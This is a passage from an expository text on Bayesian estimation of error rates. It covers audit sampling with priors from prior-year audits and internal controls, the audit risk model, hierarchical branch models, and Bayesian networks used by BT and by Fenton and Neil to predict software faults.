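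### The missing comparison

Bradley and McDaid planned, as future work, to compare the model's predictions with the actual error rates of large spreadsheets. The abstract of their companion paper, *Using Bayesian statistical methods to determine the level of error*, mentions no such comparison, and no known follow-up reports one.

The researchers followed the third spreadsheet to its end, so they could have run a first test of the method by fixing the forecast at the 100th formula and then counting the errors in the formulas after it. They report instead that the probability of meeting the limit stayed above 95%. This is weaker evidence, because the prior and the first 100 formulas still contribute to every later value of that probability. Three spreadsheets are also too few to show whether the method is calibrated. That would take dozens of spreadsheets with a forecast for each, and a second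 review thorough enough to find most of the errors that the first one missed.

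## Financial audits that draw on last year's findings and internal controls

Auditors face the same problem as spreadsheet reviewers, on a larger scale. They judge from a sample of transactions whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 200* (External Reporting Board, 2026) treats a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. In practice, auditors set a limit, such as 5% of an account's value, and try to be about 95% sure that the misstatement is below it.

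Auditors usually know something about a company's internal controls, which are its own checks against error and fraud, and they may have audited the company the year before. Researchers have argued since the 1960s that auditors should include this knowledge in a Bayesian prior. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, expected Bayesian models to become part of ordinary audits in the foreseeable future, but Derks (2023), in the thesis *Bayesian Benefits for Auditing*, reports that auditors still mostly learn and use classical methods.

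Auditors care about amounts of money, so a simple count of errors can mislead them. In an example from *Evaluating statistical audit samples*, Derks's guide to the free audit software jfa, an auditor checks 20 of 87 customer accounts and finds 4 wrong. The error rate is 20%, but the mistakes are small. The misstated fractions of the four accounts add up to 0.16, and dividing by 20 gives an estimated misstatement of 0.8%. For simplicity, the calculations below treat every item as either entirely right or entirely wrong.

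### Turning audit knowledge into a prior

Derks mostly uses beta priors with α = 1, which keep the arithmetic easy. Under Beta(1, β), the chance that the error rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^β, and each error-free item in the sample adds 1 to β. The chance falls to 5% when β reaches 58.4, so an auditor who starts with a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), needs a sample of 58 items with no errors. A more favourable prior starts with a higher β, so the auditor needs to test fewer items.

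Last year's audit can provide a prior. Suppose the auditor checked 58 items last year, found no errors and finished with Beta(1, 59). If this year's transactions were identical, the auditor would not need a new sample. Derks discounts the old evidence by the share of transactions that match last year's in customer, product, quantity and price. With a 60% match, the 58 old items count as 34.8, the prior becomes Beta(1, 35.8), and 23 new items are enough. The method is weakest for the other 40%, because new customers and products are a likely source of new kinds of error and a random sample of 23 would include only about nine transactions from that 40%.

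Derks illustrates the use of internal controls with a company whose software checks sales entries, though an employee can switch it off on busy days. The auditor finds that 60% of the sales on those days went unchecked, and Derks takes this as a 60% probability that the error rate exceeds the 5% limit. Solving 0.95^β = 0.6 gives β = 9.96, so the auditor needs 49 items. But the probability of exceeding the limit also depends on how often the staff make mistakes, so it can't be read directly from the share of unchecked sales.

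Auditors also judge a company's *inherent risk*, which is the risk of a material misstatement before considering any controls. It is higher for an uncertain estimate than for a routine payment. Many audit firms' manuals allow smaller samples when the auditor rates inherent risk and the controls favourably. In Derks's example, the manual requires 58 items if both risks are high and 32 if both are medium. Derks treats the difference as 26 imaginary error-free items, which gives a Beta(1, 27) prior.

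This makes the manual's assumption visible but does not justify it, and manuals differ widely. An office of one of the Big Four accounting firms cuts its samples by a factor of 15 between the highest and lowest risk ratings, while a Dutch public body cuts them by a factor of 2.7. These cuts would reduce a sample of 58 items to 4 and 22, respectively. A sample of 4 is enough only if the auditor was 94% sure, before checking anything, that the error rate was below 5%.

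Derks's last source of information is a comparison with similar companies. In a simulated example, a company's cost of sales is 1.9% higher than predicted from the figures of 100 competitors, with a standard deviation of 5%. Derks uses these two numbers as the mean and standard deviation of a normal prior for the error rate, cut off below zero, and needs a sample of 50 items. But honest companies' costs differ for many reasons, so such a gap is a poor measure of misstatement.

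Derks sees Bayesian methods as a way to combine several kinds of evidence, which is risky if the evidence overlaps. Adding the 34.8 imaginary items from last year's audit to the 26 for medium risk gives a Beta(1, 61.8) prior, and the auditor could approve the accounts without checking any transactions. But last year's sample may well have been clean because the controls were working, in which case the auditor has counted the same evidence twice.

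### One error in 100 items

Suppose an auditor thinks the error rate is as likely to be above 5% as below it. A Beta(1, β) prior matches this belief when 0.95^β = 0.5, which gives β ≈ 13.5. The auditor checks 100 items and finds 1 wrong, so the posterior is Beta(2, 112.5). The table compares this with a flat prior.

| Prior | Posterior | 95% upper bound | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% | Items needed if none is wrong | Items needed if one is wrong |
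|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 13.5) | Beta(2, 112.5) | 4.11% | 2.1% | 45 | 80 |
| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(2, 100) | 4.61% | 3.6% | 58 | 92 |

The classical upper bound in jfa is 4.74%, so the accounts pass under all three methods. With the even-odds prior, the auditor has to check 12 or 13 fewer items than with the flat prior. If the account has 5,000 items, the forecast for the 4,900 unchecked ones is 86 errors with a standard deviation of 60.

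The software also reports a Bayes factor, which measures how far the sample has shifted the odds that the error rate is below the limit. It is 47 with the even-odds prior and 516 with the flat prior. A flat prior gives a 95% chance that the error rate is above 5%, so the odds start at 1 to 19. The factor is larger because the odds have much further to move, not because the accounts are safer.

An auditor who finds an error can extend the sample. After 1 error in 58 items, a flat prior becomes a Beta(2, 58) posterior, and another 34 sound items bring the upper bound down to 5%. (Derks gives 33, after also counting the wrong item as sound.) A classical statistician would object that a second chance makes it easier for bad accounts to pass. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the chance of passing rises from 5.1% to 7.8%. Bayesians usually reply that the posterior depends on what the auditor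 found in the 92 items, whatever the original plan was.

### The audit risk model

Most auditors know these ideas in a simpler form, the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor approves accounts that are materially misstated. Control risk is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct a material misstatement, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own work fails to find it. An auditor who puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 60%, and wants an audit risk of 5%, can accept a detection risk of 0.05/(0.50 × 0.60), or 16.7%. If the limit on the error rate is 5%, the auditor needs a sample of 35 items with no errors, since 0.95^35 is just below 16.7%.

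A beta prior gives the same answer. If the prior is Beta(1, β) and all n items in the sample are sound, the chance that the error rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^β × 0.95^n. The first factor is the chance before sampling and corresponds to inherent risk times control risk. The second is the chance that accounts with an error rate of exactly 5% would produce a clean sample, and corresponds to detection risk.

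Leslie showed that with other priors the product can be much too low. Suppose that 75 of 100 similar companies have a material error, and that controls and audit work together miss 3% of such errors. The product is 0.75 × 0.03, or about 2.3%. But an auditor who has found nothing wrong needs to know what share of the companies that look clean are misstated. The companies that look clean are the 25 sound ones and 2.25 misstated ones, so the risk is 2.25/27.25, or 8.3%. If 90 of the 100 companies had a material error, the product would be 2.7% and the actual risk 21%. If only 25 did, the two figures would be close, at 0.75% and 0.99%.

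Leslie's calculation assumes that accounts contain either no error or an error exactly at the limit. The beta prior spreads the unfavourable cases over much higher error rates, which are easy to detect with a sample, so the simple product works there. Leslie also criticised the two-point assumption and tried other distributions. In an extreme case, with half the probability just above the limit and half just below it, the risk after a clean sample was almost 50% instead of the expected 3%, because a clean sample was almost equally likely in both halves.

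### Are the three risks independent?

Multiplying the three risks is valid if each one is conditional on the ones before it. Control risk must then refer to the material errors that actually occur, and detection risk to those that the controls missed. In practice, auditors may rate each risk separately and multiply the ratings, which assumes that the risks are independent.

Suppose half of all material errors are honest mistakes and half are deliberately hidden. Controls miss 20% of the mistakes and 80% of the hidden errors, while auditors miss 5% of the mistakes and 55% of the hidden errors. On average, controls miss 50% and auditors miss 30%, so multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 15% of errors get past both. The true figure is 22.5%, because most of the errors that get past the controls are hidden ones. With an inherent risk of 20%, audit risk is 4.5% instead of 3%.

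Critics of the model have focused on the link between inherent risk and controls. Cushing and Loebbecke argued in 1983 that auditors should assess inherent risk conditional on the quality of the controls. Leslie replied that auditors can avoid the problem by separating two kinds of control. Preventive controls, such as a locked vault, make errors less likely, so auditors should combine them with inherent risk into one prior probability of error. Detective controls, which find errors afterwards, remain a separate factor.

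Leslie also rejected the idea that weak controls imply a high inherent risk. A bank that keeps billions of dollars in securities needs vaults and guards. A firm that makes concrete supports weighing at least two tons doesn't, because people are unlikely to steal them. An auditor who treats the concrete firm's lack of a fence as a sign of high risk will check far too much. The ratings also depend on whether the auditor is assessing the risk of theft or of incorrect valuation. Securities are easy to steal but easy to value, whereas the concrete firm has to work out the cost of imported steel from its weight, the exchange rate, freight and duty.

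Leslie's separation deals with the overlap between inherent risk and preventive controls, but not with hidden errors that get past both detective controls and auditors. Derks acknowledges the objection that the risks influence each other, but keeps the model because auditors widely use and accept it. The Beta(1, 27) prior has the same weakness, because it comes from a manual that combines the ratings in the same way.

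### Branches with few or no sampled items

An auditor of a large group may have to judge dozens of branches, some with only a few items in the sample. *Stratified Evaluation*, a chapter on how jfa handles this, uses the example of a retailer with 20 branches and 144,000 items. Auditors had checked 2,575 items and found 115 wrong. They had checked 300 items in each of five branches but only 15 in each of five others, including four of the largest.

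| Treatment of the branches | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, each with a flat prior | 6.0% | 4.3% to 8.2% |
| All identical | 4.5% | 3.7% to 5.3% |
| Hierarchical model | 4.3% | 3.2% to 5.4% |

The hierarchical model pulls each branch's raw rate towards a common mean, φ, which counts as much as ν extra items. For given values of these two numbers, the estimate for a branch with k errors in n items is

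(ν × φ + k) / (ν + n)

so information passes between branches through φ and ν. If φ is 4.3% and ν is 100, for example, a branch with 3 errors in 15 items has an estimated rate of 6.3%, compared with a raw rate of 20%. The model estimates φ and ν from the data. Its prior for ν has a median of only 1.6, so the branches share little information unless their results turn out to be similar.

The hierarchical model's interval is 46% narrower than the one from estimating the branches separately. Auditors would need more than three times as many items to get the same improvement from sampling alone. This fits *Increasing Efficiency in Stratified Audit Sampling via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling*, which reports that such models reduce sample sizes by 70% to 90% across many situations.

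Part of the gain in the retailer example comes from an unfair comparison. If we weight each branch's raw error rate by its size, the total is only 3.6%. The separate analysis gives 6.0% because its flat priors add one imaginary error to every branch, which matters a great deal in a large branch with 15 sampled items. These twenty priors, though meant to be neutral, raise the estimate from below the 5% limit to above it. Lockhart (2019), in *Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors*, warns that independent priors on many quantities make it hard to learn from data. A fairer test would compare the hierarchical model with separate branches that have realistic priors.

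Sharing information across branches can also hide a bad one. The branch with 3 errors in 15 items has a 95% interval of 7% to 46% when estimated from its own data alone. The hierarchical model lowers this to 3% to 14%. That is reasonable if the three errors were bad luck, but not if the branch has a dishonest manager, so an auditor should check more items there before relying on the other 19 branches to estimate its error rate.

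A narrower interval isn't necessarily more accurate. In the chapter's other example, on subsidy claims, the classical method estimates a misstatement of 14.7%, with an interval from 12.5% to 18.3%. The hierarchical model estimates 16.6%, with an interval from 15.7% to 17.6%, which excludes the classical estimate. The data contain audited values only for the sampled claims, so they can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

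Unvisited branches raise a further problem, because auditors often have reasons for choosing the ones they visit. *A hierarchical Bayes model for multilocation auditing* (Laws and O'Hagan, 2002) presents a model for this case, developed with funding and data from the UK's National Audit Office. The auditors first sample sites and then transactions within them, so some sites have no data at all. The model relies on knowledge carefully elicited from the auditors and does not require sites to be exchangeable, whereas a simple hierarchical model would give every unvisited site the common average. If the retailer had another branch with 10,000 items, the forecast under the simple model would be 430 errors. An auditor who knows that this branch has just changed its accounting system may expect twice as many.

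Their approach builds on *Bayesian inference for rare errors in populations with unequal unit sizes* (Laws and O'Hagan, 2000), which models accounts where most items contain no error and items differ in size. The model sorts errors into categories and, for some categories, doesn't assume a fixed shape for the distribution of error sizes.

### What auditing standards allow

Auditing standards allow most of this. Under the XRB's rules, auditors may use a mathematical model of audit risk but don't have to, and assessing risk is a matter of judgement "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". Auditors must assess inherent risk separately from control risk. The XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026) defines statistical sampling as random selection combined with probability theory to evaluate the results. Derks points out that Bayesian methods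 meet this definition. The standard also links a higher assessed risk to a larger sample, and a less favourable prior has the same effect on sample size.

Last year's sample is harder to use. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, Australia's version of the rules, states that last year's tests of transactions in most cases provide "little or no audit evidence for the current period", but Derks's example counts them as almost 35 items. To defend this, an auditor would have to show that the transactions had not fundamentally changed and test this year whether the old evidence still applies. Auditors must also do some direct testing of every material type of transaction, however low they rate the risk, so they cannot approve the accounts on the prior alone.

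Auditors have more freedom to rely on earlier tests of controls. They may do so if a control has not changed and does not guard against a significant risk, provided they retest it at least every third year. But under the Indian standard reprinted by TaxGuru, they can't treat a clean sample of transactions as evidence that the controls work. Although a Bayesian would call it weak evidence, the rule helps stop auditors from counting last year's clean sample twice, once directly and once through a better rating for the controls.

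Hierarchical models fit the rules less well. Under the XRB's sampling standard, auditors can project one branch's results only to that branch, and then combine the branch totals. A hierarchical model also produces a separate estimate for each branch, but each estimate depends partly on errors found in other branches.

### When a favourable prior is wrong

A favourable prior saves work by making the sample smaller, but a smaller sample is more likely to miss a problem. The table shows how often accounts would pass because the sample contained no errors, if the prior were wrong and the true error rate were 5% or 10%.

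| Basis of the prior | Prior | Items checked | Chance of passing at a 5% error rate | Chance of passing at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Beta(1, 1) | 58 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Control switched off on busy days | Beta(1, 9.96) | 49 | 8% | 0.6% |
| Medium inherent and control risk | Beta(1, 27) | 32 | 19% | 3% |
| Last year's audit, 60% match | Beta(1, 35.8) | 23 | 31% | 9% |
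| Lowest risk, manual with a factor of 15 | Beta(1, 55) | 4 | 81% | 66% |

If an employee started a fraud this year that affected 10% of transactions, an auditor who relied on last year's results would be about 40 times as likely to miss it as one who started with a flat prior. The posterior would not reveal this risk, because after 23 sound items it is Beta(1, 58.8), almost the same as after 58 sound items with a flat prior. Derks recommends repeating the calculation with other priors. With a flat prior, 23 sound items give an upper bound of 11.7%, so the client can see how much of the assurance comes from last year.

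There is little evidence on how often auditors' priors are wrong. Derks cites experiments in which Chesley asked auditors for the probabilities of given error rates and Crosby asked them for the quartiles of their distributions, but gives no figures for the accuracy of the answers. Leslie believed that material error is more likely than not at the start of far fewer than half of all audits, but offered no data. Derks also cites studies by Chan and Smieliauskas and by Swinamer and colleagues, which found that Bayesian upper bounds equalled or exceeded the true misstatement as often as they should. These studies tested the formulas on well-known collections of audited accounts, and did not test what auditors believe about a particular client.

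Audit firms could run such a test from their own files. Under a Beta(1, β) prior, the chance that a sample of n items contains no errors is β/(β + n). If auditors assign Beta(1, 27) to many clients and check 32 items for each, about 46% of the samples should contain no errors. The figure is 61% for Beta(1, 35.8) with 23 items and 1.7% for a flat prior with 58 items. If far fewer samples than predicted are free of errors, the firm's priors are too favourable and its auditors are checking too few items.

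## Testers' beliefs about shared faults in database software

In an auditor's hierarchical model, the results from one branch change the estimate for another through a common error rate. Software testers can often be more specific, because they have an idea of which functions share code and would therefore fail together. In the late 1990s, three statisticians at Durham University worked with testers at British Telecommunications (BT) to capture this knowledge in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities with arrows for dependence and a probability table for each quantity. Wooff, Goldstein and Coolen introduced the method in *Bayesian Graphical Models for Software Testing* (2002). Their later chapter on applying it, *Bayesian Graphical Models for High Complexity Testing* (2017), covers the two main case studies again and states that BT funded much of the work.

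The method gives the probability that at least one fault remains if the software passes every planned test. It does not estimate an error rate. This approach suited BT's testers, who worked at the last stage before release, when they hoped to find few faults or none. Coolen recalls in *On some statistical aspects of software testing and reliability* (2012) that these testers did not think in numbers of faults. Most of the software was a black box to them, and it would have been hard to say what counted as one fault.

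### The card-number example

Suppose a program processes credit card numbers, and a test consists of entering a number and checking the result. Numbers can be long or short and can start with zero or another digit, which makes four input groups. The tester considers all numbers within a group exchangeable, so any of them can be used for a test.

If the program mishandles a long number that starts with zero, it may have a problem with long numbers, with leading zeros, or only with this combination. Each possible cause is a parent node in the network, with an arrow to every input group it affects. A node further up represents a fault in how the program handles length, which would affect both long and short numbers.

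Wooff and colleagues give no probabilities for this example, so the following ones are invented:

- a fault in handling length, which affects all four groups: 4%
- a fault that affects all long numbers: 10% (perhaps because long numbers are a new feature)
- a fault that affects all short numbers: 2%
- a fault that affects all numbers starting with zero: 5%
- a fault that affects all numbers starting with another digit: 1%
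- a fault that affects only one of the four combinations: 2% for each

This calculation assumes that these faults occur independently and that a fault makes the program fail on every number it affects. The program then handles long numbers that start with another digit correctly only if four possible faults are all absent. The probability of that is 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 83.8%, so there is a 16.2% chance that this group is faulty.

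The tester now enters a long number starting with zero, and the program handles it correctly. This rules out a fault in handling length and a fault with long numbers. The tester has not tried any other long numbers, but only two of the four possible causes of a fault in them remain, so the chance that they are faulty falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 3.0%.

| Input group | Chance of a fault before testing | After a long number starting with zero passes | After it fails |
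|---|---|---|---|
| Long, starts with zero | 19.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Long, other first digit | 16.2% | 3.0% | 70% |
| Short, starts with zero | 12.4% | 4.0% | 47% |
| Short, other first digit | 8.7% | 4.9% | 24% |
| At least one group | 26.5% | 8.7% | 100% |

A single passed test has far more effect here than in the beta calculation, where it would lower the mean of a Beta(2, 38) prior only from 5% to 4.9%. The reason is the assumption that a fault affects every number in its groups. If each shared fault instead had a 70% chance of affecting any particular group below it, the passed test would lower the chance of a fault in the other long numbers from 12.0% to 5.7%. Coolen describes two extremes. In the first, the software is either right for all inputs or wrong for all of them, so one test is enough. In the second, testing one input gives no information about any other. Testers' beliefs usually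 lie between these extremes, and he considers them hard to model well.

### From a ranking to thousands of probabilities

The networks for larger applications typically had several thousand nodes, and a node with three parents, each faulty or sound, needs a probability for each of eight combinations. No tester could supply all these numbers one by one, so Wooff and colleagues asked the tester to rank the nodes by "faultiness" and then judge the overall level of reliability. They chose probabilities consistent with both answers.

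In the card example, the tester might keep the same ranking but put the overall chance of a fault at 40% instead of 26.5%. Raising all the probabilities to match increases the chance of a fault with long numbers from 10% to about 16%. If a test on a long number starting with zero then passed, the chance of a fault somewhere would be 14%, compared with 8.7% under the original estimate. The test cuts the overall chance by about two-thirds in both cases, so the percentage reduction depends mainly on the ranking and the arrows. The chance that remains still depends heavily on the tester's judgement of the overall level.

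When a new version of the software arrives, the testers can reuse the old network. Wooff and colleagues suggest taking a weighted average of the probabilities from before and after the previous round of testing, with more weight on the later ones if the update is minor and on the earlier ones if it is a major rewrite. Derks's discount on last year's audit uses the same idea, but here the testers first correct the old probabilities using failure reports from customers.

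### Choosing tests by their effect on beliefs

Software without faults passes every test, so Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

P(no faults, given that all tests pass) = P(no faults) / P(all tests pass)

The numerator is the same for every set of tests, so the best set of a given size is the one that the software is most likely to fail, according to the tester's beliefs. In the card example, the best first test is a long number starting with zero, and the best second test is a short number starting with another digit. If both pass, the chance of a remaining fault drops from 26.5% to 4.0%.

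Goldstein explains in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* that if a team will repair any faults it finds before release, the designers of its test programme need to consider only the case in which all the tests pass, rather than every possible pattern of passes and failures. Computers can handle that calculation even for large systems.

The first case study concerned a major update to software similar to a credit card records system. The tester divided it into 16 areas and 168 input groups, which Wooff and colleagues arranged in 54 separate networks. One test could cover several groups. For instance, changing a customer's card meant deleting the old card and adding a new one with the right credit limits.

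The tester had planned 233 tests. The researchers calculated from the network that the best 11 would reduce the probability of at least one remaining fault by about 95% if they all passed, and that another 66 would add nothing if the other tests passed. They also designed an extra test that would cut the probability left after the planned tests by about 57%, mostly because the plan had missed one area entirely. The senior tester agreed that the test was worth adding. Goldstein later reported that an automatic procedure had found eight tests that were together more efficient than all 233.

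The second case study was smaller. A company that was running out of numbers for its customer records wrote a single-use program to renumber the whole database. The only tester knew little about how the program worked or how reliable it was, but drew up 20 tests and then helped the researchers build three networks with 40 input groups. If all 20 tests passed, the probability of at least one fault would fall from 0.80 to 0.21. At least 11 of the tests were redundant, because the other nine covered everything they did. An automatic design needed only six tests to cover the program fully by the tester's own judgements, and the tester agreed that it was better.

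The six tests also covered an area that the tester had overlooked. The gap was found while the tester was describing the program's structure, before any probabilities were involved, so a careful list of functions might have revealed it without Bayesian statistics. Wooff and colleagues say that this structuring is useful whatever testing strategy a team adopts.

The claim that six tests are enough assumes that one test fully checks an input group. Suppose instead that a test misses 20% of the faults in the groups it covers. If faults occur independently, a 0.80 probability of at least one fault corresponds to an average of 1.6 faults. Six passed tests that cover each group once would then leave a 28% chance of a remaining fault instead of zero. If two tests covered each group and missed faults independently, this chance would fall to 6%. Some of the "redundant" tests may therefore be worth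 running.

### Faults assumed to be independent

The arrows represent the dependence the tester has thought of. Everything else in the model is independent, including the 54 networks in the first case study, so a failure in one doesn't change the probabilities in the other 53. In the beta calculation, by contrast, each error raises the estimate for all the untested components. If testers found faults in ten of the 54 networks, most people would start to doubt the programmers' work in general. Wooff and colleagues suggest that a tester who finds many faults could raise the prior probabilities everywhere by a fixed percentage, which is sensible but has to be done by hand.

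The links within a network are also simplified. Shaw and Goldstein (2008), in *Generalised Bayesian graphical modelling utilising Bayes linear kinematics*, use a similar network for long and short numbers, in which the results for the two kinds are independent once the causes above them are known. They say this is often a simplification that "may not be merited in practice". A richer model would need more judgements from the tester, though, and Durham University's *Generalised Bayesian graphical modelling* acknowledges that in large problems people may be unable to specify a meaningful prior for everything. To address this, Shaw and Goldstein proposed a model that needs only averages and variances for some of the quantities.

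Copied code creates dependence between whole subsystems. Suppose programmers use the same encryption routine in two places, and there is a 5% chance that it contains a fault. Using a separate network for each copy would give a 9.75% chance that at least one is faulty, when the correct figure is 5%. If one copy passes a thorough test, the separate network for the other still gives 5% instead of zero. Wooff and colleagues call separate testing conservative because it understates the software's reliability.

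That is true only while the tests pass. If the first copy fails, the second is certain to be faulty, but its separate network still gives a 5% chance of a fault. Wooff and colleagues propose joining the networks through a common node, though this is harder to manage when different teams test the subsystems. If the networks stay separate, they recommend that the team that finds the fault tell the other team.

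Testers also allow for faults that nobody can trace to a particular function, such as an unexpected interaction between two databases. They start with a high probability of such faults across the system and lower it after each passed test. This is valid only if someone compares every database before and after each test to check that nothing else has changed, which may take too much work.

### Retesting after a repair

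A repair can introduce new faults, so some of the earlier tests may no longer count. Suppose several tests have passed, one has then failed, and the software passes that test after an engineer's repair. Wooff and colleagues distinguish three possibilities:

- The repair introduced no new faults. All the earlier passes still count.
- The repair may have introduced similar faults, in parts of the network linked to the original one. The testers ignore earlier passes for those parts.
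- The repair may have had side effects anywhere in the system. The testers ignore all the earlier passes and count only the repeated test.

The tester gives each possibility a probability, which can depend on the skill of the engineer who made the repair. The researchers therefore prefer to wait until a test has failed and the company has assigned someone to fix the fault.

In the card example, suppose a long number starting with zero passes, but a short number starting with another digit fails. An engineer repairs the program, and the short number passes. If the repair introduced no new faults, the chance of a remaining fault is 4.0%, the same as if both tests had passed first time. All the groups in this small network are linked, so under either of the other possibilities the first test no longer counts, and the chance is 19.5%. The overall chance of a remaining fault is about 5.5% if the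 engineer has a 90% chance of making a clean repair, and about 12% if the engineer has a 50% chance. In the second case, the tester has good reason to repeat the first test.

The same probabilities help managers to plan. The expected time for a test is approximately

c + q × (c + repair time + time for repeated tests)

where c is the time the test takes and q is the chance that it fails. A one-hour test with a 10% chance of failing, an eight-hour repair and five hours of repeated tests takes 2.4 hours on average. Wooff and colleagues recommend running the tests whose failure would force many others to be repeated as early as possible.

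### Tests that could expose wrong beliefs

An efficient set of tests relies heavily on the tester's beliefs, so it does little to check them. In the card example, suppose the two best tests have passed. The chance of a fault in long numbers that start with another digit is then only 2%, and a tester with other work to do would skip them. But perhaps the tester is only 90% sure that the arrows are right, and thinks that if they are wrong, this group still has its original 16.2% chance of a fault. If a test of the group fails, the probability that the arrows are wrong rises from 10% to 47%. If it passes, the probability falls to 9%.

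Wooff and colleagues call such checks diagnostic tests. They suggest keeping part of the budget for extra tests of very important functions, even when the network shows no need for them. If money remains after the software reaches its reliability target, they also suggest continuing through the planned list of tests. Coolen would include tests of the assumptions near the start, while there is still time to change the rest of the plan. As far as he knew in 2012, nobody had worked out how to design a set of tests this way.

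Testers can also compare the number of faults they find with the number they expected. Just before each test, the network gives the probability that the test will fail, and over many tests these probabilities should add up to roughly the number of failures. Wooff and colleagues propose dividing the faults found after release that testing could have caught into three categories. The most serious are faults in a place that the network treats as fully tested. For example, a tester may have thought that one 8-digit number was enough to check a program for all numbers of 8 to 16 digits, until a customer entered a 9-digit number and the program failed. The tester should then split that group of numbers into smaller groups. The next most serious are faults that the network rated as unlikely and that a test left out of the plan could have found. These faults suggest that the probabilities were too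 optimistic. The third category is faults in software that the company released knowing it probably still had some, and these need no special explanation.

### No comparison with later failures

In their chapter, Wooff and colleagues describe these comparisons in detail but report no results, including how many faults the tests found in either project or how many failures occurred after release. Goldstein's and Coolen's later accounts do not report them either.

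The figures of 95%, 57% and 74% (the fall from 0.80 to 0.21) are therefore reductions in the tester's own probability of a remaining fault, assuming every test passes. They do not show that the software had fewer faults, or that 11 tests would have found as many as 233. The testers' agreement is some evidence that the networks represented their beliefs fairly, but it cannot show that the beliefs were right. In the second project, the only tester had no experience of the program's reliability, so there is little reason to trust the starting value of 0.80.

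BT could have run a simple check of the method in the first project, where the calculation picked out 11 of the 233 tests as nearly sufficient and 66 as useless. If the testers had run all 233 on the original version and recorded every failure, they could have counted the faults that the best 11 missed. A fault that only one of the 66 "useless" tests could find would have proved that some of the tester's judgements were wrong.

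### Why few companies adopted the method

Five years after the original paper, *Using Bayesian statistics to support testing of software systems* (Coolen, Goldstein and Wooff, 2007) still described wide practical use as a goal for future research. Goldstein thought that companies would need better software for building the networks, but that the necessary change of culture was a much larger obstacle.

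Coolen gave a more detailed assessment in 2012. The statisticians and testers at BT first had to overcome differences in jargon and culture, and they took surprisingly long to agree on what to model. The testers then understood the networks quite quickly, and accepted them partly because the method clearly would not replace the testers themselves. Managers wanted different things from the method. One had to set a testing budget well before the software existed, which required estimates of how long each possible repair would take and how likely it was to succeed.

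The work was also slow and expensive. Coolen thought that statisticians would have to work with testers throughout a project, ideally with the same team over many years, and that this might be feasible only for large systems, particularly where failures threaten safety or security. Wooff and colleagues say companies can limit the cost by matching the network's detail to the problem. If the software is probably sound and a failure would do little harm, a few rough groups and probabilities are enough. If there is too little time to test everything important, the tester should take more care over the probabilities, because the final answer will depend more on them.

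Coolen believed practitioners were right to be sceptical of much academic work on software reliability, which mathematicians and statisticians had often based on assumptions that did not fit difficult testing problems. He hoped to see reports of long collaborations in the following decade. He thought companies might automate some general parts of the statistical work, but considered full automation highly unlikely. He already doubted that anyone could fully automate software testing itself, and dealing properly with the uncertainties makes the problem considerably more complex.

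## Rating the team and the process in consumer electronics and military vehicles

Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, computer scientists at Queen Mary, University of London, built networks that describe the people who write and test a program, whereas the networks at BT described the program's functions and the faults they might share. Managers rate factors such as the experience of the staff, the quality of the development process, the complexity of the problem and the testing effort. The network uses these ratings and the size of the software to predict how many faults (which Fenton and Neil call "defects") the developers introduce, how many the testers find and how many are left. Both men were also affiliated with Agena, a company that sells software for running such networks.

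### From ratings to a number of faults

The calculation begins with the size of the program. In *Using Bayesian Networks to Predict Software Defects and Reliability*, Fenton, Neil and Marquez mention an organisation whose past data suggested an average of 15 faults per thousand lines of code. A program of 50,000 lines would then start with about 750 faults. If the detection rate is 50%, testers should find about 375 and leave about 375. The network treats the number found as binomial, so it assumes that testers find each fault independently and with the same probability. The experiments with spreadsheet reviewers suggest this is too simple, because some errors are much harder to find than others.

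A project usually has several phases, and the faults left after one phase carry over into the next. In *Predicting Software Defects in Varying Development Lifecycles using Bayesian Nets*, Fenton, Neil and colleagues give an example in which three phases add 5,000, 25,000 and 5,000 lines of code. The median forecast of faults left is 93 after the first phase and 335 after the second. It falls to 293 after the third, in which most of the effort goes into testing.

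Nobody can observe the detection rate directly, so the network estimates it from ratings on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The software treats these as positions on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert must set a variance for each rating to show how strongly it indicates the quality of testing. In one example, the testers' experience gets a variance of 0.2 and a well-defined testing process gets 0.6, so experience is the more reliable sign. Setting variances is much less work than filling in a large table of probabilities.

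Fenton, Neil and their partners based the prior on published studies and company data where they had them, and on the judgement of project managers where they did not. The partners included Philips, Israel Aircraft Industries and QinetiQ, a British defence technology company.

### Good software or poor testing?

Fenton and colleagues retell a story from a software conference about a company that wanted to learn from its best projects. It picked those with the fewest faults reported by customers, including some with none in the first six months. Almost all of these turned out to be disasters. Customers had reported no faults because the software was so bad that they never used it.

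A low defect count in testing is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean good software or poor testing. The network weighs the two explanations against each other, so evidence for one weakens the case for the other. *Building large-scale Bayesian networks* (Neil, Fenton and Nielson, 2000) illustrates this reasoning with a textbook story about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes hears that his burglar alarm has gone off, but then the radio reports a small earthquake. Earthquakes can set off the alarm, so a burglary now seems less likely.

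Fenton and colleagues work through a prediction for one module, in an organisation where testers typically find about 18 to 20 faults per module. Suppose the problem is highly complex, but the testers find no faults. The predicted number of faults after release falls, but the most likely explanation for the clean result, according to the network, is inadequate testing. If customers then use the module very heavily, the network predicts that they will find many faults. But if the manager rates the quality of testing as very high, the network predicts with near certainty that the module will be free of faults in use. It also indicates that the design process was probably very good.

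A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the number of faults developers leave in a module follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 10 for good developers and 50 for poor ones. Good testers find 90% of the faults, poor testers find 10%, and every fault they find gets fixed. Each group is equally likely to be good or poor, independently of the other. Before testing, the expected number of faults that will remain afterwards is 15.

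| Faults found | Chance that testing was poor | Expected faults left | Expected faults left if testing was good | Expected faults left if testing was poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 9.6 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 93% | 32 | 1 | 34 |
| 10 | 13% | 6.8 | 1 | 45 |
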